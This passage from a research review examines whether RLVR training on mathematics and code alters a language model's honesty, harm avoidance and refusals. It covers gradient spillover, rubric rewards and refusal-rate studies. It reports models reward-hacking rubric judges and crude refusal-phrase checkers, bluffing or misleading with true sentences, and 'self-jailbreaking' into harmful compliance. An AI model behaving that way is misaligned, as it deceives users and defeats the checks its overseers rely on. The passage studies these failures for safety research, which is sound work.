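They also give a limit that holds when independence fails. The change in the safe rate can't exceed the square root of the χ² divergence, which measures how far the new pattern probabilities are from the old ones. In the worked example this limit is 0.46, ten times the actual change of 0.046. With a very small β, pattern A would take nearly all the probability and the limit would rise to about 1, which rules out nothing because a safe rate can't change by more than 1.

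Applying the theorem to values has a more basic problem. Cho and colleagues suggest that a well-designed reward can bring about independence, for instance by being zero outside the tasks it targets. On a request for a phishing email, every pattern would then score 0 and have a weight of 1, so the safe rate wouldn't change. But this is true of any reward that ignores such requests. On mathematics problems, where the reward does distinguish between patterns, almost every answer is already harmless, so there is little difference in safety for the reward to affect.

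The worry is that training on the mathematics problems will change the answer to the phishing request. The proof cannot account for this because it optimises each prompt separately, as if the model were a large table with its own row of pattern probabilities for every prompt. Developers could change all the mathematics rows in such a table without affecting the others.

### How an update on one prompt reaches another

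The spillover view starts from the fact that a neural network computes every answer with the same parameters. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) predict when RLVR will teach a model to bluff, using a first-order formula for how training on one item affects the model's behaviour on another.

Let h be the probability that the model gives a certain kind of answer on item i, such as calling a program buggy, and let xᵢ be its log-odds, log(h/(1 − h)). The gradient ∇xᵢ lists how much xᵢ would rise for a small increase in each parameter. A GRPO step on item i changes the parameters by ηPᵢ∇xᵢ, where the push Pᵢ is the total advantage of the sampled answers of that kind. If the step is small, its effect on any other item j is roughly the change in each parameter times the sensitivity of xⱼ to that parameter, added up over all the parameters. For a whole batch, this gives

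$$\Delta x_j \;\approx\; \eta \sum_i P_i \,\big\langle \nabla x_i,\, \nabla x_j \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Item j doesn't need to be in the batch or have a checker.

Imagine a model with only two parameters. On a mathematics problem, the log-odds of the rewarded kind of answer have the gradient (1, 0.5), and ηP is 0.1. Nobody grades the model's honesty about a medical question, but the log-odds of an honest answer have a gradient too:

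- If it is (0.2, 1), the inner product is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and the log-odds of honesty rise by 0.07.
- If it is (−0.5, 1), the inner product is zero and honesty stays the same.
- If it is (−1, 0.6), the inner product is −0.7 and the log-odds of honesty fall by 0.07.

With that last gradient, 20 identical steps would lower the model's honesty on the question from 90 per cent to about 69 per cent, even though no one had rewarded a dishonest answer. This would happen because the network's existing parameters determine what else changes when the checker's reward changes how the model answers the mathematics problem.

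The formula comes from Ren and Sutherland's work on how fine-tuning on one example changes predictions on others. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) adds that the influence is symmetric, so if a push on refusals shifts a model's arithmetic, an equal push on arithmetic shifts its refusals by the same amount. The paper also cites Ren and Sutherland's finding that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, which gives some hope of predicting spillover from measurements made before training.

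Training on mathematics problems might affect how a model handles dangerous requests by changing the first token of its responses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the same formula to models that refuse too many harmless requests, focuses on that token. It cites evidence that the first token largely determines whether a response is safe, because later tokens depend heavily on it. A refusal often opens with an apology, while a successful solution to a mathematics problem starts on the task immediately. Rewarding such solutions may make the model more likely to start on any task it is given, including writing a phishing email.

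Bottman and Oblomkov measured how closely two types of item are linked in models that judged whether a program was correct or buggy or, in a logic task, whether a conclusion followed from given rules. They divided the average inner product between items of different types (such as a correct program and a buggy one) by the average between items of the type whose honesty was at stake (such as two buggy programs). The ratio was between 0.84 and 1.03 in four small models, so a push on correct programs moved the verdict on buggy programs about as far as the same push on other buggy programs did.

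This is probably close to the most spillover one could expect, since both types of item call for the same two verdicts in the same format. Bottman and Oblomkov cite evidence that reinforcement-learning updates for different tasks can be nearly orthogonal, with inner products close to zero. The formula is also only an approximation for a single small step. Over a long run the gradients change, and the usual optimiser rescales the step for each parameter separately, so the formula predicts the direction in which a model starts moving better than it predicts where the model ends up.

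### Whether orthogonality protects values

Training on verifiable rewards could leave a model's values alone, even in a network with shared parameters, if its updates are nearly orthogonal to the directions that affect those values. One reason to expect this is that in a space with very many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to orthogonal. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets out this argument and then argues against it. If a model has n parameters and only d directions matter for its safety, a random update has on average a fraction d/n of its squared length in those directions. With 1,000 such directions and 7 billion parameters, that is about one part in 7 million.

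Reinforcement learning also seems to change models less than imitation does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on a new task and found that it preserved earlier knowledge and skills significantly better. They argue that a model learning from its own answers tends to find, among the many solutions to the new task, one close to where it started. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, forgetting in their experiments correlated strongly (R² = 0.96) with the model's KL divergence from its starting point, measured on the new task. This is good evidence that RLVR should disturb a model less than training on worked examples. It doesn't show that the disturbance is negligible, and the experiments tracked knowledge and skill, which may be harder to change than conduct.

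Springer and colleagues think the orthogonality argument gives false reassurance, because real updates aren't random and gradients change as the parameters move. Even if training starts at right angles to the safety-sensitive directions, the curvature of the training objective can bend its path towards them. Under their assumptions, movement along those directions grows at least with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of the movement. The damage therefore grows at least with the fourth power of training time, so doubling that time could do 16 times as much damage. The model would seem fine for a while and then appear to fail suddenly.

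The theorem applies only to the early part of training, and it assumes that safety depends on a few sharply curved directions and that the task's own curvature leads into them. It also covers fine-tuning in general, whereas RLVR has a built-in limit that imitation lacks, because the checker's reward for a problem stops changing the model once every sampled answer passes. Another result from the same paper matters whether or not the fourth-power law holds. If the starting model behaves as its developers intended, the loss of good conduct equals the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model on the prompts that test conduct. A penalty on mathematics prompts doesn't directly limit that divergence, and the correlation in *RL's Razor* was for divergence on the new task.

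Reinforcement learning experiments provide some direct evidence that a small overall inner product between gradients doesn't rule out interference. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing in turn. Over the whole model, the gradients of two domains could be almost orthogonal even when training on one substantially damaged the other. The researchers trace the interference to sparse changes along computational routes that the reasoning domains share. After the full sequence, a short refresher in mathematics raised the mathematics score from 57.66 to 66.04, so much of the lost skill was easy to restore. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly concludes that harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals without conflicting gradients, although conflicting gradients are enough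 to cause it. In its account, the model still represents the danger internally, but its later layers no longer reliably turn that into a refusal.

An average inner product near zero is therefore only weak evidence that values are safe. But none of these results shows that RLVR on mathematics damages values either, because Ding and colleagues measured skills and the other two papers are about fine-tuning in general. Experiments are needed to measure how large the spillover is.

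### What each view predicts

If RLVR leaves values alone, as the non-disturbance view holds, a model should refuse the same share of harmful requests before and after training, whether it trained on mathematics or code and however long the training lasted. The spillover view predicts that the refusal rate will change in a direction that depends on the training prompts. When every training problem has an answer, a response that declines to give one never passes, so refusals will most likely fall, and they should fall further with longer training. The drop should shrink or reverse if developers mix in prompts for which refusing earns the reward.

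**Honesty.** On both views, the model should guess more on the graded problems, because "I don't know" scores 0, as a wrong answer does, while a guess sometimes passes. Suppose a model facing a hard problem guesses half the time and abstains half the time, and 10 per cent of its guesses are right. With β at 0.2, the reweighting theorem gives guessing a weight of e^0.5, or 1.65, against 1 for abstaining, so the abstention rate falls from 50 to 38 per cent. With β at 0.001, it falls almost to zero. The views differ on questions outside the training set, such as a medical question that nobody can answer from the details given. On the non-disturbance view, the model should admit ignorance there as often as before. On the spillover view, some of the increase in guessing should carry over, most of all to questions that resemble the graded ones.

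For general conduct, such as flattery or whose interests a model takes into account, non-disturbance implies changes no larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same training. Spillover would probably improve some traits and worsen others, in a mix that varies between models. Almost any change would fit that prediction, but it becomes a real test if researchers measure the inner products first and use them to predict which way each trait will move, as Bottman and Oblomkov did for verdicts on code.

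The test proposed earlier for anchoring, which trains a model on mathematics after its honesty has dropped, could also distinguish anchoring from spillover. Spillover might raise or lower the model's honesty, but the direction would depend on the gradients, not on what the model had lost. If a reckless model and an overcautious one were made from the same original, spillover would therefore tend to move both in the same direction, while anchoring would move them back towards each other.

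## How much of honesty, harm and good judgment a program can check

If a program could grade honesty or good judgment directly, developers could train for them as they train for correct sums, instead of hoping that training on mathematics improves them too. A program can check parts of honesty, though it can't fully check even a short piece of code. The boundary is therefore less clear than the usual objection suggests. That objection is that RLVR is useful only where a verifiable ground truth exists, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) puts it, and many people conclude from it that programs can check only mathematics and code.

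### True statements and honest ones

A statement is true if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. For a language model, "belief" may mean only the answer its internal information best supports, but the distinction still holds. An answer key records facts about the world, so it can test only whether an answer is true.

A program that checks answers against an answer key can reward a dishonest answer and give no reward to an honest one. Suppose a user asks when the bridge in a small town opened. One model has no information about this bridge, but many bridges in the region date from the 1930s, so it replies, "It opened in 1934." The key also has 1934, so the model gets a reward of 1, even though it presented a guess as knowledge. Another model answers 1943 because it learned the date from a local history with a misprint. It reported its information accurately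 but gets a reward of 0.

A model can also mislead using only true sentences. Suppose an investor asks a model with access to a company's accounts whether the company has ever missed a loan payment. The model answers that the company has paid on time for the past five years, which is true, but the accounts also show a default six years ago. A program that checks each sentence against the accounts will find no error. Developers could require the answer to mention the default, but only if someone foresaw this omission, and true sentences can mislead in too many ways to list.

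A program can still check a fair amount of honesty. It can compare each factual claim with an answer key, and it can compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy over many questions. Answers given with 80 per cent confidence should be right about 80 per cent of the time. Developers can build this comparison, or credit for abstaining, into the reward. This catches a habit of bluffing, though it can't show whether any single answer was a bluff.

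Catching a lie requires some access to what the model believes. Researchers can approximate this by asking the same question many times in neutral settings and treating the usual answer as the belief. A program can then compare that answer with the one the model gives when it has a reason to mislead. This test is useful, but it only compares outputs, so a model trained against it could earn the reward by giving the same false answer in both settings. Reading beliefs from the network's internal activity might avoid that problem, but researchers would first have to establish which activity corresponds to a belief, and training might change the correspondence.

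Even comparing an answer with a key often takes more than a simple program, because "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" are different strings for the same answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses programs to grade mathematics, code and one set of factual questions. For five other question sets, including the trivia collection TriviaQA and the medical MedQA, a small language model reads the question, the key and the answer, and replies YES or NO. The researchers had two other models regrade some of the results in case the first made systematic errors. This seems a mild departure from checking by program, because judging whether two names refer to the same man is a narrow task that a person can easily audit.

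### Harm depends on facts outside the text

Suppose a user gives a woman's name and her last known employer, and asks how to find out where she lives now. The user could be a solicitor with an inheritance to deliver or a violent former husband. Both send the same message and receive the same instructions, but only the former husband goes on to hurt her.

The reward r(x,y) depends only on the prompt x and the answer y. These are the same in the two exchanges, so any checker must give both the same score. A better program wouldn't help, because the fact that separates the two cases isn't in its input. If the user adds that they are her solicitor, that wouldn't help either, because the husband could write the same thing.

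The best such a program could do is reward the answer that turns out better on average. Let p be the share of senders who are dangerous, b the benefit of helping a legitimate sender, and c the harm from helping a dangerous one. Helping is better on average when

$$(1-p)\,b > p\,c$$

If one sender in 1,000 is dangerous, helping is worthwhile as long as the harm is less than 999 times the benefit. Someone who puts the harm at 500 times the benefit would want the model to help, and someone who puts it at 2,000 times would want it to refuse. Perhaps nobody knows the probability of danger for this particular request, and the ratio of harm to benefit is a value judgment. Once people have settled both numbers, a program can check whether the model complies with the rule they wrote, as it can with a required paragraph count.

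Other requests are easier to judge because the message contains nearly everything needed, as when someone asks for a letter that threatens a named witness. But a program still has to recognise a refusal, and checking for stock phrases is easy to game. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model with a crude pattern-matcher that gave full reward for phrases such as "I am sorry". With ordinary GRPO, the model soon earned almost the maximum reward, but its answers had not become correspondingly safe according to a stricter judge.

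### What a moral answer key records

An answer key for a moral question records how certain people judged a case from a short description. A model that matches the key has predicted their judgment. It may have done so for their reasons, for other reasons, or by using cues in the wording.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested how far people and language models that reach the same moral verdict also give the same reasons. They used 500 short cases from ETHICS, a widely used set of moral questions, taking 100 from each of its five areas: commonsense morality, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and character. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, and seven models judged the same cases under the same instructions. In the first three areas, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list, such as harm, truthfulness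 or promise-keeping.

The verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority's in 88 to 89 per cent of cases. The annotators agreed with one another about as often, although a majority verdict is easier to match than one person's.

The reasons matched much less closely. Where annotators could pick several principles, Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both parties chose by the number either chose. If one party picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and honesty, the overlap is one third. The other two rows below show how often the two parties agreed on a single choice.

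| Reasons compared | Between human annotators | Between annotators and models |
|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense cases (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.350 |
| Principles, duty cases (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.235 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.537 |
| Reason for a justice verdict (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.648 |

The figure of 0.235 is only slightly below the 0.265 that people reached among themselves. Most of the shortfall comes from people choosing different principles for the same case, and the models add a little. The better evidence of a real difference is that the models diverge from people in a consistent direction. In one case, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it irrelevant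 to the duty to pay, while all the models marked it morally wrong. Across the duty cases, the annotators' most common choice was "irrelevant", at 37.9 per cent, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time.

An answer-key reward would give both reasons full marks, but the difference could matter in a new case. A model that rejects excuses only when somebody has done something bad should accept the irrelevant but innocent excuse that the car is new. It isn't clear that these models work that way, because they may use "morally wrong" for any bad excuse. When the excuse for not walking a dog was that it had a walk yesterday, several models also rejected it as morally wrong.

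The study also has only five annotators, all with a broadly Central European background, and the reasons a model states may not be what produced its verdict. Machidon and colleagues treat the majority verdict as a point of comparison and "not as moral ground truth". Training on such a key would teach a model to predict these annotators' verdicts, but the key can't be used to check whether those verdicts are right.

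### The same limit inside code and mathematics

Tests can miss errors even in code, which is supposed to be the easy case. Suppose a function should report whether a year is a leap year, and its tests cover 2023, 2024 and 2000. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three. It is wrong about 1900, which was not a leap year because century years must also be divisible by 400. A test for 1900 with the right expected answer would expose the error. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1970, testing can show that bugs are present, but never that they are absent.

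Testing every possible input would show whether a program is correct, but that is rarely feasible. A function of two 64-bit integers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take around 10²² years. Passing the tests therefore doesn't prove that a program is correct, even if the tests contain no mistakes.

A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification on every input, but someone has to write the specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes this. Some choices can't be settled by adding requirements. A proof could show that a hospital's program ranks kidney patients strictly by waiting time, but not that waiting time should decide who gets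 the kidney. The people who write the specification decide that, and the checker enforces whatever they choose.

Mathematics has its own version of the problem, because the same answer can take many forms. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, looked at answers such as matrices, inequalities and piecewise functions. They collected 168 cases in which a standard rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the key. Human labels sided with o3 in 94 per cent of them. (The cases are all disagreements, so this doesn't mean that the rule-based checker is usually wrong.)

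They then trained a small model with different graders and measured its average score over several benchmarks:

| Grader during training | Trained on mostly numerical answers | Trained on complex mathematical answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.31 | 13.31 |
| Rule-based checker | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| Small model built for checking | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| Large general model (GPT-OSS-120B) | 30.45 | 31.80 |

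The choice of grader hardly mattered for numerical answers. When answers were complex, training with the rule-based checker lost most of the benefit, and training with the small checking model left the model worse than before training, although that checker had agreed with human labels in about 83 per cent of the disputed cases. So for some mathematics problems, a language model is currently the best available checker. This weakens the claim that only programs can check answers, and it leads to an ambitious proposal to let language models grade everything else as well.

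### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to one particular question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned such lists into training rewards for medicine and science. A strong language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria and labels each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model in training produces 16 answers to the question, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judges them against the criteria. GRPO then raises the probability of the answers with above-average scores, as it does when the scores come from an answer key.

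In the version with explicit weights, the reward for an answer ŷ to prompt x is

$$r(x,\hat y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where c_j is 1 if the judge finds criterion j satisfied and 0 otherwise. The weight w_j is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10.

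One of their examples concerns a patient with severe acidosis. A standard formula gives 780 units of bicarbonate in total, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The weighted rubric has two essential criteria, applying the formula and recommending the safe dose. It also has three important criteria (explaining the partial dose, showing the steps and using the patient's data), one optional criterion and one pitfall.

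A brief hypothetical answer recommends 150 units and explains, without any calculation, why a larger dose would be risky. It earns 1.0 for the dose, 0.7 for the explanation and 0.9 for avoiding the pitfall, which makes 2.6 out of 5.3, or 0.49. A longer hypothetical answer works through the formula, cites all the patient's data, interprets them correctly and recommends the full 780 units at once. If the judge credits its working, it earns 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 2.7, or 0.51, so the dangerous answer narrowly wins. A judge giving one overall mark might well notice the danger, and Gunjal and colleagues got their best results that way, but the final weighing then happens inside a language model, where nobody can inspect it.

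Even so, their results are good. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the best rubric method scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than training on scores a judge gave without a rubric. It also scored up to 7 per cent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. GPQA-Diamond is scored with an answer key, so that smaller gain can't have come from giving answers that the judge tends to score highly. On HealthBench, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation.

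A further experiment, on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, compared the effects of giving the judge reference answers and rubrics. Training on the judge's unaided marks gave a score of 23.9 per cent. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7, and a rubric written without a reference answer raised it to 32.0. A rubric based on a reference answer raised it to 35.9, slightly above the 34.8 for rubrics written by people. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from information that experts had already put into the reference answers.

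Gunjal and colleagues also observe that RLVR is a special case of their formula, with a single criterion that compares the answer with a key. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't make rubric scoring as reliable as an answer key, because with a rubric c is GPT-4o-mini's judgment rather than a comparison of two strings.

### References, anchors and trained judges

Other researchers compute the reward during training without a language model. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first had GPT-4o-mini write reference answers to open-ended questions, pick out the keywords for each main point, and write short Python programs to check features such as length and formatting. These programs and a keyword match then determine the reward. The match score for each point is the length of the longest sequence of keywords, not necessarily adjacent, that appears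 in the same order in the reference and the model's answer, divided by the length of the longer keyword list.

For example, a reference answer on household chemicals might have the keywords bleach, ammonia, chloramine and ventilate, in that order. An answer that mentions ammonia, bleach and chloramine matches only two keywords in order, so it scores 2/4. An answer claiming that mixing bleach and ammonia does not produce chloramine, and that there is no need to ventilate, has all four in order, so it scores 4/4 even though its advice is false and dangerous.

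Such an answer may be rare in practice, because a model that already gets the facts right before this training is unlikely to start producing it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 39.8 on five benchmarks of open-ended answers, compared with 37.2 when trained with a rubric judge and 36.3 when trained to imitate answers to the same 10,000 prompts. Imitating ten times as many examples gave 38.5. The benchmarks test how well a model answers and follows instructions, so the scores are weak evidence of its honesty.

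Wang and colleagues come closest to extending checkers to harm. They wrote several versions of each harmful request or moral case. Some were in a form that a rule can grade, such as multiple-choice questions. Others were open-ended, and many of these used the kind of story people tell to talk a model out of refusing. A frozen language model graded the open-ended answers. An extra term in the training objective pulled the trained model's average reward on the open-ended versions towards its average on the checkable ones, without pulling the checkable average towards the open-ended one.

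A case counted as solved only if the model handled every version of it correctly. On new safety cases, built differently from the training set, the share solved rose from 13.7 per cent with plain GRPO to 60.8 per cent with the extra term. On new moral cases, it rose from 14.7 to 47.8 per cent. With the extra term, the model that had learned to say "I am sorry" still earned the crude reward, but its answers now satisfied the stricter judge as well. This is decent evidence that training on checkable cases can make related open-ended behaviour more reliable. However, the rules graded safety and moral questions directly, so the result doesn't show that training on mathematics improves values. The safety cases came from AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests, and the checkable moral cases had unambiguous answers. The request for the woman's address would have no agreed checkable version.

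Aggarwal and colleagues go furthest towards a universal grader. They train a language model to judge answers, using verifiable rewards for correct verdicts, then use its comparisons between answers to train another model. They report that this method outperforms both rule-based checkers and conventional reward models, on mathematics and on instructions without a checkable answer. They describe it as a special case of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the established name for training on a model's judgments.

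*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) presents a "general-purpose verification framework" in which a language model assigns continuous scores. In one test, the model compared pairs of robot videos and picked the one showing more progress. It was right 87.4 per cent of the time, compared with 70.8 per cent when the same model gave whole-number marks. A grader that errs on about one pair in eight can be very useful, but people who hear "verifier" will probably expect something closer to a proof checker.

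### Whether this is still verification

The sceptic's reply to all these methods is that they bring back human or model judgment under the name of verification. In that case the old problem returns with it, because a model can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the worry in one line:

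$$\text{judge's score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Random errors in scoring largely average out over many answers, but biases don't. If the scoring favors long or flattering answers, for example, training can raise the score by making answers longer or more flattering.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this happens. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used) or a strong one. At regular intervals, they had three leading models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one. With either judge,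 the most common error was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

A better judge therefore removes much of the problem, but it can't fix a poor rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model's answers before and after training with the strong judge. The three checking models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they compared the answers without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07) but less factually correct (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

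The likely explanation is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9 per cent penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it might be false, padded or misleading. Gunjal and colleagues had already found that including pitfall criteria made no difference to their scores. The evidence is limited because each configuration had one training run, the explanation rests on correlations, and the three checking models might miss the same problems as the judges they were checking. Still, these limits do not easily explain why the same three models reversed their verdict once the rubric was removed.

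Researchers are trying to fix the problems with rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly ignores some criteria at each training step so that the model can't adapt to a fixed list, and reports that dropping 30 to 50 per cent works best. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that measures taken during training don't fix defects in the rubric itself, and tries to correct those defects before training starts. Rubrics can also make ordinary RLVR stricter. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions, which can't be detected by checking the final answer against an answer key.

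The sceptic's reply is mostly correct, but it treats every use of a judge alike. A model judge does the same job as a program when it decides whether two formulas are equivalent, because a person can look up or work out the right answer. There is no such answer to check against when it decides whether a response is good overall. Training can't make a fixed judge more lenient, just as it can't with a program, but the judge can still be consistently wrong. In the analysis by Yi and colleagues, repeated training moved the estimate towards whatever value was built into the verifier. By analogy, rubric rewards would tie a model's conduct to the views of the rubric's writer and the judgments of the model that applies it. That may be sensible with a physician's rubric, and developers can grade conduct this way on purpose, as OpenAI has done with selected traits. But it does not tie the model to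 a truth independent of anyone's judgment.

These extensions also help much more with some of the original cases than with others. A judge that reads only the answer has no more access to the model's beliefs than an answer key does, and it still can't see who is asking for the woman's address. Moral judgment gains the most, because a rubric can cover reasons as well as verdicts. For the driver in the stolen car, it could include a mark for noticing that the theft has nothing to do with the toll. But somebody has to decide which reasons earn marks, and when Machidon and colleagues asked people which principles lay behind their verdicts in such cases, any two people's answers overlapped by about a quarter on average.

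## What training on mathematics and code does to the refusal of harmful requests

If training on mathematics or code doesn't change a model's values, the model should refuse as many harmful requests afterwards as before. If it does, the model will most likely refuse fewer. Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other on this. One concluded that RLVR maintains safety, while the other found that models complied with most harmful requests after training on harmless reasoning problems. But most of the large increases in compliance came from supervised fine-tuning, and neither study cleanly tests how a large amount of RLVR affects a model that already refuses harmful requests.

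### Eight trained models and their starting points

Cho and colleagues, who proved the reweighting theorem, also compared eight models before and after further training. All eight belong to Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. Six were trained with RLVR, five on mathematics and one on code, and the other two with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions.

Each pair of models received the same 1,418 prompts from five sets. The largest set, I-BeaverTails, contains 1,000 harmful requests of many kinds. The others cover hate speech (178 prompts), physical safety (100), harmful questions (100) and polarising topics such as immigration (40). Every response began with the words "Let's think step by step", and the models received no system message about how to behave.

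A classifier from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, labelled each response harmful or not, and another model scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4. For each prompt, Cho and colleagues subtracted the starting model's result from the trained model's. This paired design stops differences between prompts from distorting the comparison.

Across the six RLVR models, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1), while the average harmfulness score barely changed (−0.019). After supervised fine-tuning, the share rose by 24.75 points and the score by 0.828.

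The claim that RLVR maintains safety is based on these pooled figures. The statistical test was for a rise in average harmfulness across all the pairs, so a large fall in one model could offset smaller rises in the others.

### What the pooled figure hides

For each run, the table below averages the published HarmBench rates for the five sets, weighted by the number of prompts in each set. Alibaba had already trained the models with "Instruct" in their names to act as assistants.

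| Starting model | Training | Harmful before (%) | Harmful after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8 | 39.4 | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8 | 51.0 | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on mathematics (GRPO) | 26.0 | 28.6 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code (GRPO) | 14.5 | 15.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics (GRPO) | 14.5 | 16.9 | +2.3 |
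| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics (GRPO) | 9.8 | 13.8 | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.8 | 25.0 | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.8 | 44.1 | +34.3 |

The pooled fall in harmful answers comes entirely from the two runs that started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that answered about 60 per cent of the prompts harmfully before any RLVR. One of those runs used REINFORCE++, an alternative to GRPO. In the other four RLVR runs, the share of harmful answers rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

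The largest of these rises was in the model that started out safest. On I-BeaverTails, the 32-billion-parameter model's harmful rate rose from 0.099 to 0.157, or 58 more harmful answers per 1,000 requests. That is nearly four standard errors even ignoring the pairing, so chance variation in the answers is an unlikely explanation. The average score from the second grader also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. But the model hardly changed on the other four sets, and the average rise across all five, weighted equally, is only 0.7 percentage points. The result also comes from a single training run, so a second run might have gone differently.

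"Maintains safety" is therefore too strong for the three instruction-tuned models, which are the ones that had been trained to refuse. Their harmful rates rose by 0.6 to 4.0 points. These increases are small compared with the effect of supervised fine-tuning, but the 32-billion-parameter model gave about two-fifths more harmful answers than before.

The models in the table had different training histories, so they don't provide the test of anchoring proposed earlier. The most harmful model improved while safer ones got slightly worse, which looks a little like anchoring, but the models still ended far apart, at 39 to 51 per cent for the mathematics model and 14 to 17 per cent for the instruction-tuned ones.

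The mathematics model may not have learned to refuse. The HarmBench classifier doesn't count vague or very short answers as harmful. After the REINFORCE++ run, the model's harmful rate on I-BeaverTails fell from 62.6 to 38.0 per cent, but its average harmfulness score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. One possible explanation is that its harmful answers became less specific.

### How much each model learned

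The runs in the last three rows of the table started from the same 32-billion-parameter model, so they give the fairest comparison between RLVR and supervised fine-tuning. RLVR raised the harmful rate by 4.0 points, while the two fine-tuning runs raised it by 15.2 and 34.3. However, RLVR also taught the model very little. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent with RLVR, while the fine-tuned models reached 93.2 and 91.6 per cent. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, RLVR raised accuracy from 13.3 to 16.7 per cent, a gain of one problem, while the fine-tuned models reached 60.0 and 53.3 per cent.

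The training problems may have been too easy. Cho and colleagues list the training set as GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, in one table and as the harder MATH collection in another. The starting model already solved 95.5 per cent of GSM8K's test problems. GRPO provides no training signal when every sampled answer to a problem is correct, so training on GSM8K would have changed the model very little.

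So how much the models learned may explain part of the safety gap between the two methods, but probably not all of it. RLVR raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 64.6 to 78.2 per cent, a larger gain than either fine-tuning run achieved, while its rate of harmful answers rose by only 2.6 percentage points. However, Qwen2.5-7B had not been through assistant training and already answered 26 per cent of the prompts harmfully before RLVR, so it had fewer refusals to lose. The evidence doesn't include an instruction-tuned model that learned a great deal through RLVR.

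### How a model argues itself out of refusing

Yong and Bach (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Self-Jailbreaking*. They tested nine reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a benchmark of plainly harmful requests. GPT-5 rated each final answer from 1 to 5 for how far it helped with the request, and any rating above 1 counted as harmful. The reasoning models gave harmful answers to between 60 and 95 per cent of the prompts, compared with fewer than 5 per cent for their non-reasoning counterparts.

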